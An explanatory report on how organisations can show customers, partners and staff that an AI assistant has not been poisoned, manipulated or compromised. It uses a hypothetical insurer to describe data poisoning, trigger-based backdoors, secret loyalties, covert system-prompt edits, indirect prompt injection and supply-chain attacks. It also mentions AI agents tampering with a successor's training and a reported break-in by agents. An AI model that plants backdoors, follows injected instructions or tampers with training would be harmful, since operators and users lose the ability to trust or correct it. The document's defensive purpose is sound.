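# Building stakeholder trust that AI systems have not been poisoned, manipulated or compromised

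## The parts of an AI system and how each can be compromised

An AI system has integrity if no one has made secret or unauthorised changes to it. The term comes from information security, where integrity is one of three goals, along with confidentiality (keeping private things private) and availability (keeping the service up). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that integrity is the neglected one of the three. Companies fix outages because they lose money the same day, and the theft of models has at least prompted serious study, but a system that has been tampered with can keep working and making money for months.

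An organisation that runs an AI system may have to convince customers, partners and employees that nobody has tampered with it. Assurance usually means grounds for this confidence, backed by evidence that others can examine. Gathering that evidence starts with an inventory of the system's parts, because what a customer calls "the AI" is usually a model plus many other components, and an attacker can target any of them.

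### An insurer's assistant

A hypothetical insurer has an assistant on its website that answers questions about cover and claims. The assistant runs on an open-weight model, which means the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. The insurer downloaded the weights from a public model-sharing site and fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on several thousand old customer chats that a contractor had cleaned and labelled.

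When a customer asks a question, software searches a store of company documents and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model also receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before any user's message. The model can look up a policy, open a claim and keep short notes on returning customers. Harder cases go over the internet to a larger model hosted by an outside provider. Eight parts of this system affect what the customer reads.

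| Part | In the insurer's assistant | Who could change it, and when | What a customer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public text behind the base model; old chats for fine-tuning | Anyone who publishes on the web, before the base model's training; the contractor or an insider, before fine-tuning | Usually nothing; perhaps a slant, over many chats |
| Weights | The base model as fine-tuned | The original developer before release; an intruder or insider who swaps the file later | Worse answers after a crude swap, nothing after a careful one |
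| Model files and loading code | The package around the weights and the scripts that open it | Whoever uploads the package or maintains the scripts, at download or update | Nothing; the harm falls first on the insurer's machines |
| System prompt | Instructions on tone, scope and when to refer a case | Any employee with editing rights, or an intruder, within minutes and after launch | Odd remarks if the edit is clumsy, skewed advice if it is not |
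| Document store and memory | Policy wordings, price lists, claims guides; notes on customers | Staff and suppliers who add documents, and outsiders whose text gets in, at any time | A wrong figure, stated with confidence |
| Tools | Policy look-up and claim opening | The developers of the connected services, at any update | A wrong balance or a missing claim |
| Serving software | The programs, settings and routing rules that run the model | Engineers, the cloud supplier and package maintainers, at any update | Small shifts in quality or tone |
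| Outside provider | The hosted model for harder cases | The provider's staff or an intruder there, on any day | Different answers to the same question, without notice |

Each row includes a large amount of software written by other people. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical system from 48 open-source projects and counted their dependencies. The total came to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The dependencies added nearly four lines for every line in the chosen projects.

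Ordinary software with a mismatched part tends to crash in a way that helps identify the part, while an AI system in the same state usually goes on giving plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a team whose assistant gets worse during two weeks in which people rebuild the document index, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt. The dashboards look healthy throughout, and the team may learn of the problem only when complaints pile up. All three changes are innocent, but a malicious change could look the same, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that a system has not been compromised.

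### Why reading the code is not enough

An expert can read the insurer's system prompt, or the rules that send hard questions to the outside provider, and work out what they are for. Cesarano and Monperrus call such parts symbolic because somebody wrote the logic down. They class weights as trained artifacts, whose behaviour comes from data and a partly random training process. Inspecting the weights file does not reveal that behaviour.

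Suppose someone has trained the assistant to approve any claim that mentions a certain garage. That preference is spread across the billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned, so it doesn't appear as a readable instruction in the file. The program that runs the model is the same one that would run an uncompromised model. Banerjee and Aarne similarly contrast altered code, which security tools can flag, with poisoned training examples, which can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in it.

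### Poisoning, manipulation and compromised infrastructure

**Poisoning** means planting material in the data a model learns from or consults, to change its behaviour. Attackers can poison the base model long before the insurer is involved. Developers collect pre-training text, the large body of material from which a model first learns language, largely from the public web. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that some training sets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

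An outsider who plants poisoned text on the web can't be sure that it will survive filtering or have any effect, though the quantity needed is small (a few hundred documents in one set of experiments). Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs an insider, who can study the filters and shape the poison to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet this data less strictly than web text. At the insurer, the labelled chats are the obvious weak point. If a company trains on customers' thumbs-up ratings, outsiders can also poison the data by submitting many dishonest ratings.

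A model can also be poisoned before the insurer receives it. NIST cites research in which hidden behaviour in a pre-trained model persisted after downstream users fine-tuned it. The insurer therefore cannot assume that training the model on its own clean chats has removed any hidden behaviour.

**Manipulation after launch** changes the prompts, documents, memory or settings around a model and leaves its weights alone. It is quick, and the best-known example required no machine learning. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints a company statement that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 one morning and circumvented the review process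 for such changes. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee made the change and that the company explained it nearly two days later.

Users caught that edit because it was clumsy. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tried the bot herself, told Newsday that whoever made the change had evidently made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. An earlier, less conspicuous edit to Grok's prompt, in February 2025, told the model to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that users spotted it because they could read the prompt. The insurer's customers cannot read its prompt, so they would probably not notice an instruction to mention one repair chain slightly more often than the others.

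An attacker can also compromise the system after launch through its document store. Planting a page there is a form of poisoning, since the model consults it, but *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such stores, points out that the attacker needs access only to the store, not to the training process. Neglect can do similar damage. *RAGStress* (2026) describes a test on a store of 182,546 documents with faults like those that accumulate in real stores, such as figures not updated after a policy change, typing errors in numbers, and pages that contradict each other. Some of these faults overturned between 25% and 72% of the answers that the clean documents had supported. The researchers generated the faulty pages with a language model, so the rates may not carry over to a real company's files. If an assistant quotes a customer last year's insurance excess, the customer cannot tell whether an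 attack or neglect caused the error.

Documents can carry instructions as well as false facts. NIST explains that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may treat a sentence in a retrieved page as a command. This is called indirect prompt injection. The same technique can also target an assistant's memory, where the effects last longer. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that Microsoft's security researchers found dozens of companies using such buttons on web pages to insert hidden instructions into the memory of visitors' AI assistants and skew later recommendations.

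**Compromise of the infrastructure** affects the files, programs and machines used to store, run and connect to the model. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that could run an attacker's code on any computer that loaded them. Early in 2026 attackers got into the build process of LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting programs to language models, and published a tampered release that stole cloud passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus, who recount both cases, also describe subtler points of control. A routing rule can send customers to a different version of a model without changing any model files, and a compressed copy of a model often keeps the original's name although it behaves a little differently.

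The outside provider is the part of the system the insurer can see least. On one widely cited test, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and the businesses that relied on it had no earlier version to go back to. Cesarano and Monperrus treat this as a silent update by the provider, not an attack, but an attack would look much the same to the insurer.

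### Sabotage and subversion

An attacker's goal matters as much as how they gain access. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which covers a range of attacks that make the model serve the attacker. A sabotaged model is slower, less capable or less reliable, and ordinary performance tests have a good chance of catching it.

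Broad bias is at the mild end. Banerjee and Aarne have political slant in mind; for the insurer, an example would be an assistant that plays down claims from one region. Because the slant appears in every relevant conversation, an evaluator can find it by asking many questions on the subject, though people will argue over what a neutral answer would be.

A backdoor is harder to find because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The assistant might approve every claim that contains a certain odd phrase and handle all other claims correctly. A tester who never types the phrase would see nothing wrong. An attacker can also combine the routes described above. Banerjee and Aarne note that a swapped system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted earlier in the weights.

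The extreme case is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to serve the interests of one party, such as a state, a company or an executive, across many situations. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes this from a simple backdoor on two scales. One is how widely the disposition activates, from a single password up to constant monitoring for opportunities. The other is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed output up to whatever would most help the party it serves. For example, an insurance assistant with a full secret loyalty to a parts supplier would favour the supplier in one chat, suppress a complaint about it in the next, and behave normally when the supplier had nothing to gain.

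Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalty" for this full version and judge that current models lack the awareness and independence for it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) produced narrower versions in the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they trained small open-weight models to favour one politician under specific conditions and to act as normal assistants otherwise. Whether present methods could produce the full version is an open question. The closest recorded case outside the laboratory is Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended, and observers could not tell from the answers alone whether it was.

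### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers of the most advanced systems, and terrorist organisations as willing but less able. They set aside criminals who are after money, arguing that stealing a model or holding data to ransom pays better and takes less skill. That may well hold for a frontier laboratory, but it fits an insurer badly, because a claims fraudster has an obvious use for a backdoor. The companies that Microsoft caught planting instructions only wanted to be recommended more often.

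Suppliers are a second group, and the insurer has many, including the base model's developer, the labelling contractor, the maintainers of thousands of packages and the hosted provider. A supplier can be the attacker, but it can also be the first victim, as LiteLLM's users found.

Insiders already have the access that outsiders would have to steal. Junior engineers handle the data and the weights directly and attract little notice. Executives are harder to guard against because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and pressure the people who would investigate. A safeguard that relies on the chief executive for final approval doesn't protect against the chief executive, as employees and partners may reasonably point out.

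The last part is AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent could tamper with the training of its successor, though they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to do so. That judgement now has to be weighed against the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The insurer faces a more ordinary risk, which is that a coding agent with permission to edit prompts and deployment scripts can change whatever an engineer with the same permissions can.

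### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Three basic tools recur in almost every defence. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. If someone alters the excess in the insurer's price list from £250 to £520, the file's new hash will look nothing like the old one, and a nightly comparison will expose the edit. NIST recommends the same check for training data from the web, with the publisher posting the hashes and the downloader recomputing them. But an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it.

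A digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key vouched for a file, deals with that weakness. When the insurer finishes fine-tuning, its release manager signs the weights with a private key, and the serving machines reject any file whose signature does not verify against the matching public key. An attacker who copies a poisoned model onto the server cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

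Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. The insurer's record might give the base model's hash and show that the model was downloaded on 3 March, fine-tuned on 6 March on version four of the labelled chats, and approved for release by two named people. If the contractor later turns out to have been dishonest, the insurer can tell which models were trained on the contractor's work.

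These checks establish that a file is the one somebody vouched for, but not that it was sound at the time. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster and produces weights with a backdoor in them. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the record is in order. Repeating the training elsewhere would not expose the tampering, because even two untampered runs of the same procedure produce different weights.

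## Deciding what to promise customers, partners and employees

The insurer's marketing team wants to put "Our AI has not been tampered with" on the website. The insurer can show that last night's weights carried a valid signature, but it can't show that nobody poisoned the web text another company used to train the base model years ago. The sentence covers both, so the insurer would be promising something it can't know. What it can promise depends on who will rely on the promise, what they will use it for, and how much of it they can check.

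### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is one party's attitude towards another, and trustworthiness is a property of that other party. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) bases a formal account of trust in AI on this distinction and treats the two as fully separable, so people may trust a model that doesn't deserve it and distrust one that does. A company that sets out to "build trust" can therefore succeed without making its system any safer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill often uses the example of Bernard Madoff, whose investors trusted him with billions. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that his clients trusted him too much, and that the proper aim is to place and refuse trust intelligently.

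A much-used account of what makes someone seem worth trusting comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They trace that willingness partly to the truster's own temperament and partly to three perceived qualities in the other party:

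- **Ability** is skill in a particular domain. For the insurer it means being able to keep intruders out and to notice when one gets in.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit. An insurer has it if it would tell customers about a compromise that they would never have discovered.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the truster accepts, including matching deeds to words.

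Integrity in this sense is the honesty of people and companies, which differs from the integrity of a system. An honest insurer can still be running a poisoned model. The promise therefore has to cover the company's ability to detect tampering as well as its honesty, because honesty alone offers little assurance.

Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when people can check the other side's references and past conduct but have not yet seen how it treats them. They expect benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops. A broker considering connecting to the insurer's assistant is at the early stage. Both ideas are propositions for testing, and they describe one person's trust in another, so they apply only loosely to companies and software.

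Under their definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable without control, a check that removes the vulnerability also removes the need for trust. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures, likewise says that people who have proofs or guarantees don't need to trust. But she adds that guarantees are always incomplete, and that every elaborate safeguard rests in the end on trusting someone. A broker's engineer who watches the insurer recompute a hash no longer has to take its word that the file is the approved one, but she still has to trust the people who approved it. A good promise tells people what the evidence covers and what they still have to take on trust.

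It also matters what exactly people are trusting. Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust that a particular contract will hold, where a contract is any expected behaviour, written or not, and that nobody can discuss the trust sensibly until the contract is explicit. A customer might trust the assistant to quote the right excess but not to assess a claim. Freedom from tampering is a separate contract from accuracy, because an assistant that nobody has tampered with may still misquote a policy. A customer who reads "not tampered with" as "correct" is relying on a promise the insurer never made, and the insurer should anticipate that misreading.

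### A test for deserved trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. The user may turn out to be right, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the trust is unwarranted because it would not change if someone secretly made the model worse. Whether trust is warranted can therefore be tested by measuring how much people trust the system, changing how trustworthy it really is, and measuring their trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

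The insurer can run a rough version of this test on its own security page. An engineer sets up a test copy of the assistant, alters a price list in the document store, and checks whether the page's green tick changes. If it stays green, it does not reflect the state of the documents, and any confidence it gives visitors comes only from how the page looks. Most trust pages that consist of logos and statements of values would fail this test, as would a partner contract on its own. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a person's belief that an AI will keep to a contract may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the AI is.

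A long record of good answers in testing is decent support for a promise about the assistant's ordinary answers, but poor support for a promise that nobody has tampered with it. *Trust in AI* (2022) describes using evidence of a model's behaviour to estimate how likely it is to keep a given contract, then using that estimate to help decide how closely humans should supervise it. This works well for quoting excesses, since tomorrow's questions will resemble today's. But Jacovi and colleagues state that it depends on an evaluation that only a model able to keep the contract could pass. A backdoor breaks that condition, because a compromised model passes every test that lacks the trigger.

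### What each group relies on

Customers rely on the AI system's answers and on the insurer to handle what they type carefully, which may include details of an illness or a burglary. They see only their own conversations, so they can't detect a slant that shows only across thousands. They can check an answer against their policy or ask a person to confirm it.

A partner has more at stake and more means of checking. Suppose a broker connects its quoting software to the assistant, and the assistant's answers go into letters to the broker's clients. If someone plants instructions in the insurer's document store, the broker's software may receive them too, and the broker will have to answer to clients who have never heard of the insurer's assistant. The broker also has engineers and lawyers who can read a change log, sit in on a check, and sign a confidentiality agreement to see material the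 insurer would never publish.

Employees use the assistant, explain its answers by telephone, and take the complaints. A claims handler who reads forty answers a day is much better placed than any customer to notice that one repair chain keeps coming up, but the insurer shouldn't assume that she will. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey of attitudes to AI, found that two in three employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half had avoided revealing when they used AI in their work. Hiding AI use makes detection harder, because someone looking into a run of odd letters may not suspect the assistant if staff have passed off its text as their own. The findings cover AI at work in general, mostly free public tools, and a company's own assistant may get more scrutiny or less.

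| Group | Questions they are likely to ask | Evidence they can examine themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Is this answer really the company's position? Who pays if it is wrong? | The policy clause to which the answer links; a saved, dated transcript; written confirmation from a named member of staff; a public page of past incidents |
| Partners | Could a compromise at the insurer reach our systems or clients? How soon would we hear? | Logs of file checks; the list of components; test reports under a confidentiality agreement; the notice period in the contract |
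| Employees | Is this the same tool I learned to use? Can one manager change it alone? Whom do I tell if it looks wrong? | The current system prompt and its change history; standard questions with approved answers; a reporting channel that shows what became of earlier reports |

Opening the prompt's history to staff gives a dishonest employee a better idea of which changes attract attention. For most companies, the benefit of more people checking the history probably outweighs this risk, since an insider who edits prompts can usually read the history already.

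### What the surveys measure

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They sampled about a thousand people in each country and matched them to the adult population by age, gender and region, though the match was not perfect everywhere. About 54% of respondents were wary of trusting AI systems. In advanced economies 39% trusted them, compared with 57% in emerging economies. People everywhere rated AI's technical ability higher than its safety and security, so an insurer's customers may well believe that its AI assistant works but doubt that it is secure.

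Four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance mechanisms such as reliability monitoring, human oversight, adherence to international standards and independent third-party assurance. The researchers had also surveyed 17 countries in late 2022. Since then, the importance people attached to such mechanisms had risen in all 17, while trust in AI had fallen in most of them. The share of employees in these countries who said their organisation used AI had risen from 34% to 71%.

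This result is encouraging for anyone about to spend money on evidence, but there are reasons to discount it. Respondents were predicting how they would react to safeguards in general, and none had read a log or audit report and then decided whether to share their details. KPMG, which helped to fund the study, sells assurance services, although the university team designed and ran the research independently.

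The survey barely covers tampering. Its headline findings on risk cover cybersecurity, privacy, misinformation and manipulation, inaccurate results, lost jobs and lost human contact. Cybersecurity is the closest to tampering, but respondents who ticked it may have been thinking of stolen data. None of the assurance examples is specific to tampering either, and a model with a backdoor could pass reliability monitoring for years. The four-in-five figure is therefore not evidence that customers want proof that a model hasn't been tampered with, or that they would believe such proof.

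O'Neill has a more basic objection to this sort of number. In the Reith Lectures, she points out that people who tell pollsters they distrust a profession still use its services, and that their conduct is a better guide than their answers when they have a choice. She adds in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that polls record attitudes to a type, such as bankers, while a person deciding what to do needs a judgement about one bank. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she accepts that consumer rankings can help people to place trust, but only if a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. An assistant whose prompt and documents change every week isn't a standardised product.

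The insurer could learn more cheaply by showing thirty customers a draft of its promise and asking what they think it rules out. If twenty say it rules out wrong answers, the draft needs rewriting.

### Whether more disclosure brings more trust

O'Neill thinks it is largely a mistake to assume that a company with nothing to hide should publish everything and that people will trust it more when it does. She observed in 2002 that openness in Britain had expanded enormously while reported trust had fallen. Seven years later, she told auditors that two or three decades of stricter accountability had coincided with declining trust, and that in any other field people would suspect the remedy.

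The decline in trust is weak evidence, partly for reasons she gives. She concedes that scandals and incompetence could explain it. The evidence for the decline also comes from the polls whose value she doubts, and elsewhere in the Reith Lectures she says there isn't good evidence that people trust less than they did.

O'Neill's account of how disclosure can fail is much stronger. Publication removes secrecy but does not necessarily remove deception. People who know that their words will become public may be less candid, as when a headteacher writes a bland reference. Large amounts of unsorted material leave readers more confused than before, unless somebody they already trust sorts it for them. As people circulate and rework documents, readers lose track of who vouched for what. O'Neill concludes that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a specific source and run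 some check on it. If the insurer publishes a list of the thousands of software packages inside its assistant, a partner's security team can compare it overnight with a register of known flaws, but a customer can do nothing with it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust in the most advanced AI developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because outsiders are right to be wary of companies that assess themselves. They propose an outside auditor who has access to the private material and publishes conclusions at a stated level of assurance. O'Neill also wants independent judgement from people with the time and experience to assess the evidence. Customers would still have to trust someone, but it would be the auditor rather than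 the insurer.

In at least one case, though, users caught a change because they could read the prompt, when Grok's was edited in February 2025. The prompt was a few paragraphs of plain English that anyone could compare with the bot's behaviour, so disclosing it easily passes O'Neill's test. The disclosure also lowered trust in Grok, at least among those who noticed the edit. Jacovi and colleagues would count that as a success, since distrust that comes from a real failing is warranted and a responsible developer should want users to have it.

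None of this shows how a page of security evidence would affect the insurer's reputation. The survey asked about safeguards in the abstract, and O'Neill was writing about hospitals, schools and government. The page would assure customers that nobody had poisoned the insurance assistant, but some may never have imagined that anyone could. The reason to publish the evidence is that people who are able to check it can then do so. A company that judges the page by how much people approve of it will be tempted to remove the parts that worry them.

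Some things can stay private. O'Neill holds that deception is the real threat to trust and that secrecy often does no harm. The insurer may withhold its rules for detecting suspicious edits if it says that it is doing so, but it may not imply that it has evidence it lacks.

### "No evidence of tampering" and "these items match"

A cautious lawyer would probably change the marketing team's sentence to "we have found no evidence of tampering". That is more honest, but the reader may learn almost nothing from it, because a company that never checked for tampering could truthfully say the same.

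How much a clean result should reassure people depends on how likely the tests were to find a backdoor. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model has a backdoor, and *d* the chance that the tests would catch one. Assume that the tests never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a backdoor is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). Suppose the insurer starts at 5%. If its tests would catch nine backdoors in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they would catch only one in ten, it falls only to about 4.5%. The public statement would be the same in both cases, so a company that reports finding nothing should also say what it looked for, how it looked, and how often the same method has caught tampering planted to test it.

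A partner can check aEstatement such as "On 30 June we compared 14 model files and 212 policy documents with the approved copies, and all of them matched" by asking for the list and watching someone repeat the comparison. A reader can also see that the statement covers only the items on the list. It can still be false if someone has corrupted the checking software, or true but unhelpful if someone tampered with the approved copies before approval.

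The insurer should claim a match where it can compare against a clean copy. No such copy exists for hidden behaviour in weights, so the best it can offer is to search for that behaviour and describe the search in full.

### Writing claims that people can check

The promise "Our AI has not been tampered with" has several faults. "Our AI" covers eight parts that different people control. "Has not been" has no start or end date, so it covers both the base model's training and the future. It is unclear whether "tampered with" includes a provider's unannounced update. The promise also includes no way for anyone to find out that it has stopped being true.

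To repair it, the insurer takes one part of the system at a time and writes a claim about it that a record or a test could show to be false. It then adds the exclusions, the date or period, the evidence and who may see it. It also lists the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to support the claim, and the event that would make the insurer withdraw the claim. These last two items follow a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They had the leading AI developers in mind, but the proposal also suits an insurer's assistant, which changes just as often.

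Here is what the insurer might write at the end of June 2026.

| Part | Claim and scope | Date | Evidence | Assumptions | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | The weights serving customers are the ones that two named managers approved in March. Excludes the hosted model. | Every night, 1 April to 30 June | Log of signature and hash checks; partners may watch one | The signing key stayed secret; nobody altered the checking software | A check fails or the key leaks |
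| Fine-tuning data | Every labelled chat traces back to a conversation in the insurer's archive, and staff re-read a random tenth of the labels. Excludes the base model's training text. | Review finished 5 March | Hash of version four of the chats; reviewers' notes | The archive is genuine; the unread labels resemble the ones staff read | A chat turns out to have no original, or the contractor proves dishonest |
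| System prompt | Two people besides the author approved every change to the live prompt. | 1 April to 30 June | Change history; hourly comparison of the live prompt with the approved text | Nobody changed the prompt and changed it back within the hour | The live prompt differs from the approved text |
| Policy documents | Price lists and policy wordings in the store match the legal team's copies. Excludes suppliers' guides and notes on customers. | Night of 30 June | Hash comparison, with a list of the documents | The legal team's copies are correct and current | A document fails to match, or an approved change takes more than a working day to arrive |
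| Hidden behaviour | Testers looked for listed kinds of hidden behaviour in the fine-tuned model and found none. | Tests ended 20 June | Test report, including the share of deliberately planted backdoors that the tests caught | A real backdoor would resemble the planted ones | The weights change, or researchers publish a kind of backdoor that the tests would miss |
| Hosted model | The provider has stated in writing which version serves the insurer, and answers to 200 standard questions stayed within their usual range. | 1 April to 30 June | The provider's statement; daily results | The statement is true; a harmful change would shift these answers | The provider changes the version, or the answers leave the range |

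These claims differ greatly in strength. Those about model files and policy documents can be checked by direct comparison. The claim about the prompt depends on people following a review procedure, which they can bypass, as someone at xAI did in May 2025. The hourly comparison is meant to catch edits that were never recorded in the history. For the hosted model, the insurer is mostly relaying another company's assurances and should say so.

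The claim about fine-tuning data is weaker than it sounds. If the contractor had slipped ten poisoned chats into several thousand, a random tenth would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and the staff member who read it would still have to recognise it as poison. With only three poisoned chats, the chance drops to 27%. The insurer could re-read every chat, which would take some weeks, or it could keep the one-tenth sample and leave that figure visible to partners.

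The table does not cover the base model's original training text, the assistant's connected tools, its serving software, or the notes the model keeps on returning customers. The insurer should publish this list beside its claims, uncomfortable as that is, because readers who discover the gaps themselves will reasonably wonder what else is missing.

Each claim also needs an owner who can withdraw it on the day the condition occurs, without first asking the sales director or the chief executive. If the owner is unsure whether a failed check means tampering or a botched update, they still withdraw the claim, because it asserted a match and the check didn't find one. The company can decide separately what to tell people about the cause. Committing to this in advance is one of the few ways a company can show something like benevolence, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, before anything has gone wrong,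 because it gives up the option of keeping quiet.

Partners should get the whole table. Most customers will not read it, so the insurer owes them a short but accurate statement, such as "Every night we check that the assistant's policy documents are the ones we approved. If a check fails, we switch the assistant off and say so here. These checks can't catch every kind of interference. If an answer matters to you, ask us to confirm it in writing, and we will stand by what we confirm."

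The last sentence of that notice helps a customer more than any of the evidence does. The insurer can keep a promise to stand by its written confirmations whatever has happened to the model, including things no test would have found, so the loss from a tampered answer falls on the company that chose to run the assistant. Employees need a similar promise, because they take the calls when an answer turns out to be wrong. They need to know that a handler will not be penalised for reporting odd behaviour in good faith, or for overriding the assistant and turning out to be mistaken.

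## Recording and checking where training data came from

The insurer wants to claim that every labelled chat used to train its assistant came from a conversation in its archive. Staff can support that claim only if they keep records while they prepare the data, because nobody can reconstruct those records from the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne describe most of the necessary steps with the largest AI developers in mind, but nearly all of these steps are easier for a company with a few thousand chats.

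### Keeping the record

For each batch of data, staff record where it came from, when they obtained it and what permits them to use it. For web text, Banerjee and Aarne want a stable address and a timestamp. For the insurer's chats, the entry would include each conversation's archive reference, the export date, and the licence or privacy notice that allows the company to train on customers' words. Recording the licence helps with security as well as legal compliance, because someone has to find out who supplied the data. If nobody can identify the supplier, the batch doesn't belong in the training set.

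Staff then hash every version of the dataset. They hash each chat separately, as well as the whole file, so that they can tell which chats have changed. The insurer should compute the first hashes when it exports the chats, before the contractor receives them, so that staff can detect any changes the contractor makes.

The hashes won't reveal tampering if an intruder can alter both the data and the hashes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets people add files but not change them, as well as tight limits on access, copies in several places and regular re-hashing. For a cheap version, the insurer could put the chats in a write-once cloud folder and the list of hashes in an account run by a different administrator.

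The chats change several times between export and training. One script removes names and policy numbers, another drops very short chats, and the contractor labels the rest. For each step, the log needs to record the script version, the hashes before and after, and the number of chats that went in and came out. An auditor can rerun a script and check that the hash matches. Labelling can't be rerun this way because it depends on a person's judgement, so the log records the labeller's name and the time. The counts matter because someone could bias the model by deleting every chat in which staff criticised one repair chain, and every remaining chat would still match the archive.

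Some of the data may be synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. For instance, the contractor might use a model to write extra examples of rare claims. The log should record which model wrote each example and what instructions it was given, because a model can pass on a preference to another model trained on its text, even when the text seems unrelated to that preference.

Two people should approve any change to the dataset or to the filters that screen it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker may find it easier to swap a good filter for a worse one than to get past the good one. The approvers need to see the altered chats, not just a summary of them, or the second approval adds little. Banerjee and Aarne admit that companies avoid many of these measures because they slow people down. The insurer changes its training data only a few times a year, so it has less reason to avoid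 them.

The last step is to test the filters by planting samples they should catch. The insurer could slip 20 invented bad chats into a copy of the contractor's delivery and count how many the filter and the human reviewers find. If the count fell from 18 to 6 between deliveries, somebody may have weakened the filter. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a filter that misses 14% of such chats would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. The test also covers only the kinds of poison that somebody thought to plant. Staff need to remove the planted chats before training and can use the hashes to confirm that they have.

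### How little poison a simple backdoor needs

This procedure exposes changes made to the data after the insurer starts keeping records. It can't show that the data was sound to begin with, which is a particular worry for a base model trained on the public web. How serious this is depends on how much data an attacker needs to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times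 as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every configuration three times.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. To measure this, the researchers tested each model on 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, models of every size finished training with rises above 200, while 100 documents were not enough. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

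A smaller set of experiments extended the result to fine-tuning, the stage that uses the insurer's own data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If the insurer's contractor had planted poisoned examples of this kind, adding more clean chats would not weaken their effect much.

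The study's backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure but would be little use to a claims fraudster. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, whose staff worked on the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code.

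### What later studies added

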